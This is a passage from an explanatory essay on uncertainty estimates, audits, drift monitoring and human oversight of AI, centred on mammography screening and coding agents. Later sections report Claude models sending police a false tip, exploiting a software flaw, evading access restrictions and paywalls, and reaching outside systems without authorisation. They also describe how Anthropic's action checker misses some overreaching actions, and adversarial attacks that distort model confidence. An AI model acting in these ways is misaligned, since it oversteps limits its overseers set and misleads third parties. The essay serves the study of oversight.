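Vara describes a mammography monitoring system called ATMON that checks whether a site as a whole remains in scope. It tracks scanner changes, daily performance signals, and detection and callback rates. If these move outside set limits, it returns the site to full human reading. This should catch a new scanner or a lasting drift, but it is not designed to recognise one unusual exam. Kelly and colleagues showed why such monitoring is needed when they ran Google's mammography system live in British clinics and found a distribution shift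 that required a new threshold.

### Regulatory status

In September 2026, Vara received the first CE mark (the European safety certification for products) for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The mark covers only organised population screening, and at least one radiologist must read every exam that the software doesn't clear. National guidelines determine whether a screening programme may use the software.

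Vara cites PRAIM as evidence for the certification, but PRAIM tested software that assisted two radiologists. Vara also funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. The most direct trial evidence comes from AITIC, which tested autonomous clearing with a different product, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. ScreenPoint stated in March 2026 that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certificate covered that use.

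Other medical fields had autonomous AI tools earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The Verge reported in 2022 that a chest X-ray tool from the company Oxipit had a CE mark for autonomous use, and that American radiology organisations opposed such use. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices such as Vara's, but only from August 2028.

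Britain is taking a more cautious approach. A trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second of two mammogram readers (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). One radiologist would still read each exam.

### What screened women say

For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) held discussions with 40 Australian women of screening age. The women watched videos about the technology and then compared four ways of using it. They consistently rejected having software read every mammogram alone.

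The women disagreed about letting the system clear only low-risk exams. Supporters thought this would leave radiologists more time for difficult cases. Opponents wanted a person to decide on every mammogram, and some suggested that people should at least review a sample of the cleared ones. The accuracy the women demanded ranged from that of radiologists to 100%.

The discussions took place in 2022, before any of these trials had reported. Better results might persuade some of the women, but those who wanted a person to read every mammogram mostly did not change their minds after seeing the evidence presented to them. The group was also younger and more educated than Australian women of screening age, and it excluded anyone who had had breast cancer or had seen it in a close relative or friend.

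## Checking the estimates after deployment

Some of the Australian women wanted people to review at least a sample of the exams that software clears. This makes statistical sense because engineers need confirmed answers to check uncertainty estimates against.

### What the reviewed cases hide

The clinic in the earlier example has 10,000 exams and 70 cancers. Software clears 6,000 exams, and doctors read the other 4,000. For simplicity, we assume the doctors miss no cancers in the exams they read. The clinic then buys a new scanner, and the software flags only two-thirds of the cancers on its images, as it did on the Philips images in Switzerland.

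| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among cleared exams (unknown to the clinic) | 6 | 24 |
| Cancers that doctors find in the other exams | 64 | 46 |
| Known cancers that the software flagged | 64 of 64 | 46 of 46 |
| All cancers that the software flagged | 64 of 70 | 46 of 70 |

According to the clinic's records, the software flags 100% of cancers on both scanners, because doctors can find a cancer only in an exam the software passed to them. The true share falls from 91% to 66%, and the miss rate among cleared exams rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The drop from 64 to 46 known cancers is a clue, but younger patients or chance could also explain it.

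Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail decisions, where nobody learns whether a defendant jailed until trial would have come back to court. In medicine, learning the true outcome can take years and, as *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* points out, may require tests beyond normal care.

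Reweighting can sometimes correct the bias. If doctors read one in ten exams of some kind, each exam they read counts ten times. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) lists three conditions for this. The records must include the variables that influenced which cases got an answer, the selection must not otherwise depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting an answer. A fixed clearing threshold breaks the last condition because doctors never read exams below it, so there are no answers from those exams to reweight.

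### Random audits

The remedy is to give every cleared case a known chance of review. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software reports as normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because most problems with medical devices go unreported.

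If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, the error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. One error would raise that upper bound to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. A clinic that tolerates 1 miss in 2,000 needs about 6,000 audits without a miss to show that it meets its target with the same confidence.

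Good software will often fail a test that allows no misses. The software in the AITIC trial missed about one known cancer per 1,800 cleared exams. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 cleared exams would find no misses only about one time in five, even though the rate is well below the 0.1% limit. A clinic that wants to show that its software meets the limit should plan a larger audit that allows a few misses.

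The calculation also assumes that the auditor is always right. In 10 of the 11 AITIC misses, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, so a single auditor would have found roughly half of them. If auditors catch only half the misses, the limit after 3,000 clean audits is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

Auditors should not know what the software decided, since radiologists in PRAIM spent less time on exams it had tagged "normal". *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for conversations. An automated judge and a person label each sampled conversation independently, and if they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and decides. A clinic could do something similar by mixing exams the software has cleared into the doctors' ordinary reading list. Nash and colleagues suggest that this would also help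 radiologists stay in practice at recognising a normal image.

A company can run the same kind of audit before launch to choose its threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) assigns each pilot task one of several candidate thresholds at random, and experts grade the answers that pass. This measures the error rate among the answers each threshold would release.

### Auditing more where errors matter most

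A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. Suppose a clinic clears 60,000 exams, a tenth of them from a new scanner. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 from that scanner. The clinic can instead audit 1,500 exams from each scanner and correct for the imbalance afterwards:

| Scanner | Exams cleared | Exams audited | Misses found | Exams each audit stands for | Estimated misses |
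|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 54,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| New | 6,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The estimate is 60 misses in 60,000 exams, or 0.10%. Dividing the 7 misses by the 3,000 audits would give 0.23%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many exams from the worse scanner. In general, the overall error rate is the sum of each group's error rate multiplied by its share of all cases. The same method lets a company whose agents both draft emails and send payments audit a larger share of the payments, where a mistake costs more.

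The groups can also be based on the model's own confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimate stays valid even if the confidence is unreliable, because validity depends only on random sampling within each group and correct weights. Unreliable confidence only makes the audit less efficient.

Auditors can also choose individual cases in proportion to their estimated chance of being wrong. A case with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. This finds rare errors faster, but a confident wrong answer is unlikely to be selected and gets a very large weight if it is. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore applies the method within groups, which limits the effect of unreliable scores.

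Sampling groups at different rates may only modestly reduce the number of human reviews. In an example where an automated judge predicts human ratings well in one group and badly in the other, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a reduction of up to 12.9%. Learning about a particular group is a stronger reason to sample it more heavily.

Changing an audit plan partway through can invalidate the statistics. *CleanScore* (2026) advises using pilot data to set the number of audits in each group before the real audit starts. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) lets auditors shift effort as results come in, but it requires error limits that remain valid whenever auditors check them.

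### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Audits take time, so engineers would like to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without labelling them. If the model's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence on those cases estimates its accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses a threshold instead of an average. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled cases right. Engineers find the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed. If only 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

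"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" (Garg et al., 2022) presents a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The method uses labelled data from before deployment to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples above it matches the model's accuracy. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimate. In the paper's tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The paper also proves that estimating accuracy without labels is in general as hard as finding the best possible model, so every such method relies on some assumption about how the data have changed. This one assumes that a given confidence still corresponds to the same chance of being correct.

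A more recent method, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately, which helps when some classes are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested it on skin lesion images from several institutions and on distorted photographs in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). Its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of sensitivity, the share of each class that the model detects, were off by 15.8 points. Sensitivity is the number a screening clinic needs, and with errors that large, the clinic might notice a fall from 91% to 66% but would probably miss a smaller one.

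MOVAL's developers expect it to work when the scanner or hospital changes but the patients and the definition of the disease do not. After a more severe change, they recommend checking a small labelled sample. But a change of scanner alone can make a confidence-based estimate wrong. The low scores on the Philips images would have counted as evidence of healthier women. Outside medical imaging, *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) found that two types of label-free estimate greatly overstated accuracy on some real networks of linked items.

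### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Monitors that compare recent inputs with the training data, such as SafeML, need neither labels nor calibrated confidence. They rely on the assumption that a change in the inputs indicates a change in the error rate.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested this assumption on two public chest X-ray models. They first altered the models' internal features only in directions that the last layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. They then applied 30 image changes, such as blur and altered contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%.

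The researchers also tried to predict how much each change would worsen the Brier score. The average shift in the output probabilities worked best, while the feature signals did no better than always predicting the average damage. However, a feature signal best predicted losses in AUROC, so no single monitor covers every kind of harm. Both models performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and all the changes were artificial. Still, the test with unchanged outputs shows that a harmless change in the inputs can set off an alarm.

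The opposite failure, in which the right answers change while the inputs look the same, is worse because an input monitor cannot detect it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats detecting this kind of drift as a test on labelled data and calls for new ways to approximate the labels.

### Tests that engineers can read at any time

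Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests avoid this problem and are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 0.1%. An auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on errors. Each error multiplies the money by 5, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.996. If the error rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. At lower error rates, the auditor tends to lose. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The clinic can therefore check after every case and raise the alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the life of the system. If the true error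 rate is 0.5%, it takes roughly 900 audited exams on average to trigger the alarm.

Unlabelled cases can speed this up. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. For example, if the predicted labels give an error rate of 4%, but on the labelled cases they underestimate the error rate by one percentage point, the corrected estimate is 5%. The correction keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid even if the second model predicts badly.

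The researchers tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor that used both kinds of images raised the alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels never raised it. The gain over labels alone was small, and the test allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm. A stricter limit would have lengthened the delays. Because these monitors track the average error since launch, a long period of low error can also hide a recent increase for some time.

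The false-alarm guarantee depends on its own assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test for change that requires exchangeable scores. The models in the study forecast 96 steps ahead, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, and one odd stretch of data affects many scores in a row. In simulations where nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with independent targets and in 58 or 59 of 60 with overlapping ones. Using only every 96th forecast fixed the problem when the scoring rule stayed constant. A clinic could have a similar problem if it counted several images of the same woman as separate cases.

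### Recalibrating and retraining

After an alarm, the easiest repair is to recalibrate. If cancer has become more common but looks the same on the images, engineers can often estimate the new frequency from unlabelled exams and adjust every probability. When the frequency doubles from 0.5% to 1%, a stated risk of 0.1% becomes about 0.2%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) adds a sequential test of whether such a proposed correction fits the new data. If the disease looks different on a new scanner, this correction is wrong, and the clinic needs labelled exams to set a new threshold or retrain the model.

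Retraining on the system's own decisions can entrench its mistakes. If the clinic counts cleared exams as healthy, the 24 cancers that the software missed on the new scanner become training examples of healthy breasts, and the next version may give such images even lower scores. A lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts, so if it wrongly rejects some type of applicant, it never finds out that they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems that are retrained on such incomplete outcomes. People may also change their behaviour in response to the model, which also alters the data.

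Leaving unconfirmed cases out of training is safer than guessing their labels, but the model then learns nothing about them. Dunn and Beltran describe this problem in drug discovery, where chemists rarely tested compounds that looked dangerous. Safety models therefore have little data on these compounds, and generative AI now proposes similar ones. In screening, random audits supply the missing labels, but the clinic has to keep some audited exams out of training to test the new version on. It also needs new audits after each update, because 3,000 clean results for the old version are not evidence about the new one.

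Systems that update themselves continuously can interfere with their own monitors. Han and colleagues found that their self-correcting forecaster adapted to a lasting change within one 96-step forecast period. Its errors then looked normal again, while those of an unchanged copy of the original model stayed high and still revealed the change. When the forecaster received feedback only as it would in practice, it also did worse than the original model in 29 of 30 comparisons. Keeping a frozen copy running therefore gives engineers a clearer alarm and a way to check whether the updates help.

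### Inputs that distort confidence

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but someone may also distort a model's confidence deliberately. A person who can slightly alter an image may be able to change the model's confidence without changing its answer, and checking only the answers will not reveal this.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this on four models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its range, without changing the model's answer. On unaltered images, the typical confidence measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83. An attacker who knew which answers were right lowered this to 0.09 or less, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. An attacker without that knowledge could still push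 the AUROC below 0.5 for the two measures tested. In the worst case, a filter that normally stopped 90% of wrong answers let through 85% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped.

Adversarial changes to inputs can also distort the uncertainty estimates of other kinds of model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) finds that small changes to images shifted the uncertainty of Bayesian networks enough to make selective prediction fail, although raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that changes to a question can shift a language model's stated confidence without changing its answer.

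The defences are weak so far. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes to resist the attack, but the probes became more robust only by losing the information that made them useful. Using a separate model to check the answers worked while the attacker had no access to the checker, worked less well once the attacker could query it, and failed completely once the attacker could see its internals. The main attack requires full access to the model, so companies can reduce the risk by keeping both the model and the checker private. The researchers did not attack methods that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, so it is unknown whether those are more robust.

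### Operators who feign uncertainty

An operator can also manipulate a model's confidence estimates. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could make its model report low confidence for them and send them into a slow manual review, which looks more like caution than discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is feasible. In one test, the researchers trained a model to give about 60% confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, while still predicting correctly who would repay. Overall accuracy stayed at 92%, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the manipulation.

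A calibration check exposes the trick, because the model was correct for 94% of the group while reporting low confidence. An auditor can look for such gaps by running the model on reference cases with known answers. But a company may refuse to hand over its model, and a dishonest company could submit made-up confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove, without revealing the model, that it ran its actual model and that the calibration error is below a limit.

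On a laptop, the proof took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but more than five minutes per image for a large image network. At that speed, 3,000 images would take over 11 days. The check also works only if the reference set contains enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models built in good faith are often miscalibrated too.

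## Safeguards when people review fewer decisions

Many organisations count on a person to catch the errors that a system's own estimates miss. This works only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious clinical errors inserted. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the physicians given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course may have reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, and the trial had no untrained group for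 comparison.

Explanations are not a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the expert corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, the expert gave up a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make experts give up correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

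In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026), pathologists improved their diagnoses with the model's help more often than they worsened them. Adopting a wrong prediction did harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), but the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so about one in ten of its mistakes did harm. If the same pathologists used a less accurate model, or one working outside its scope, wrong predictions would probably do harm in far more than 0.2% of observations.

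### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies assign to them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors escape responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error. Working conditions make oversight harder, since overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025).

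Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Imperfect reviewers can still be useful. In the Swiss study, the radiologists found every cancer that the software missed on Philips images. But they had read those exams without the software, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they would do as well after seeing a low score.

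Another reply is that review serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want a person to listen to their circumstances, even if that person is no better than the software at predicting repayment. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument for giving a hearing to people who object than for a hurried review of every case.

The pathology trial is a better answer to Green because it measured what reviewers did with the advice. It is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, but its results apply only to readers, models and workloads similar to those in the trial.

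### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Coding agents are an extreme case of this problem because they may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Code can only read files by default, and the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* reports that it needs the user's permission to edit files or run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of these requests and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a pattern called approval fatigue.

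Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Measuring fatigue would require knowing what share of harmful requests users accept and whether that share rises through the day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval more often, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

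Anthropic interprets the data as people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The data fit this interpretation but don't show that the interruptions stop harmful actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

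Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Testing this would require checking whether the agent asks before the steps that go wrong, not just counting how often it asks. The tests of agents' stated confidence described earlier give little reason to assume that it does.

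Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications from single actions and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the figures probably overstate how much people supervised the agents.

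### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was running an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

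Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from the company on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

A confidence threshold would probably not have prevented this. The task was to do something on the page, and filling in a form is easy, so even a perfectly calibrated estimate of success could have been close to 100%. It would have measured whether the form would go through, not whether anyone should send it.

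The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and most of the cases were "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Uncertainty estimates have limited value here too, because an agent may correctly judge that the permitted route will fail and then look for another.

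### Limits on what the system may do

An authority limit restricts a system's actions however confident the system is. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's test instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A program outside the model that blocked every form on external sites would have stopped the tip without judging whether it was destructive. Such a rule also blocks harmless forms, which matters more for an agent used to book restaurants than it does in a test.

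Limits can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. Engineers therefore have to test the barrier itself, for example by trying to reach an outside address before each run.

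Choosing reversible actions where possible limits the damage from mistakes that aren't caught beforehand. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a further check, because the user can restore earlier versions from version control. Deleting files on a shared server gets more scrutiny. An agent can often choose the safer form of an action, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. A wrongly cleared mammogram is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible, because the clinic can recall the woman at any time but has no reason to do so until it discovers the mistake.

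### Checks that ignore the agent's own account

In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the second model got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

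The check has two stages. A quick filter that errs towards blocking looks at each action, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true share could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

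When the checker blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person. The checker is itself a Claude model, so it and the agent may miss some of the same problems, as members of an ensemble can. A checker from another developer, or a fixed rule where one exists, would be more independent.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another automatic check, which Anthropic built for its own tests. If the check detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the police tip was not an escape, so a monitor that looks for escapes might not flag a form. By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and said it would stay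 off until the company could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Widening autonomy in stages

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it increase automatically with capability. They define five levels by what the user does, from operating the agent directly to only observing it. A developer can therefore keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

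A clinic could first let software score exams while two radiologists still read all of them. If the results are good enough, it could then let the software clear the lowest-scoring tenth. The clinic would audit a random sample of the cleared exams and raise the cut-off only if the audits support it. It should also decide in advance what would make it return to the previous stage, such as a new scanner or a certain number of misses.

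The gradual change among Claude Code's users is a looser process because it rests on each user's impression. Seeing no disaster in 750 sessions is some evidence of safety, but it would still be consistent with an average rate of one serious failure per 250 sessions. Staging protects against granting too much authority too early, but not against failures too rare to appear at the earlier stages or kinds of case that only arise later.

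### After something goes wrong

Logs let people reconstruct what happened if someone searches them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for security incidents and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

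Incident reporting warns the people affected and lets other developers learn from a failure. In the police case, Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the notification followed nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only those last nine days. Faster detection would have required an alarm on form submissions or more frequent searches of the logs.

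A right to contest decisions gives people a way to correct individual errors that look negligible in an average. It works best when people know that a decision was bad for them. A rejected borrower knows this at once, but a woman whose cancer the software missed is told that her result is normal and has no reason to contest it, so screening has to rely more on audits.

Someone also has to be accountable for the system, and that person needs the power to delay a launch, pay for audits and switch the system off. Holding the front-line reviewer accountable instead would repeat the problem Green describes, because a reviewer with 30 seconds per case would take the blame for a design that someone else chose.

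### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match. Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the trial with 44 trained physicians suggests that awareness won't be enough.

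Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also protect it against manipulated inputs and, if it keeps learning in use, limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later learning. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It doesn't mention calibration or uncertainty estimates, so a developer could state an average accuracy and reveal little about how reliable individual decisions are.

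Neither article binds developers yet. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

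Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

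Green points out that the word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation might escape the rule by having someone rubber-stamp each output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in more cases, but they must tell the people affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

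Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, treats human involvement as meaningful if the reviewer actively weighs the system's recommendation, considers other relevant information, and has the authority and competence to override that recommendation. This is a better test than whether a person clicked a button, but it covers the reviewer's powers and conduct rather than results, so a conscientious reviewer with full authority could pass it and still miss most of the system's errors.

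### Where review is worth its cost

Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, five of them dangerous. The table compares three arrangements. It assumes that a hurried reviewer catches 40% of dangerous actions and a careful one 90%, and that the automatic check has the error rates Anthropic measured for both stages.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's time | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
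| Five seconds on every action | 1.4 hours | 3 |
| Automatic check, then five minutes on each of the 8 or so actions it blocks | 40 minutes | 1.3 |
| Five minutes on every action | 83 hours | 0.5 |

The automatic check is safer than hurried review here if it catches more than about 44% of the dangerous actions. Careful review of everything is safest, but it would take about ten full-time reviewers.

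The argument for reviewing fewer decisions is that people have limited attention and waste most of it when they review every decision. People can also become the bottleneck, as Waymo's remote helpers did in the San Francisco blackout. Adding an expert doesn't always improve on a good model, either. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not automatically better than the AI alone. Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on automation bias also support it.

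Human review is most worth keeping where mistakes are severe and hard to undo, and where nobody has measured how well the replacement works. Anthropic says its automatic mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Software is unusually easy to supervise because anyone can run the code and see whether it works, whereas in medicine or law, checking an answer may take as much skill as producing it. Reviewers also notice problems that no one built a monitor for, and they supply the confirmed answers that audits need. Restoring review later may be difficult if reviewers such as radiologists have lost practice or moved to other work.

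Before an organisation removes its reviewers, it can measure how much they contribute. It can add cases with known errors to their normal queue, at a realistic rate and without telling them which ones, and count how many the reviewers catch.
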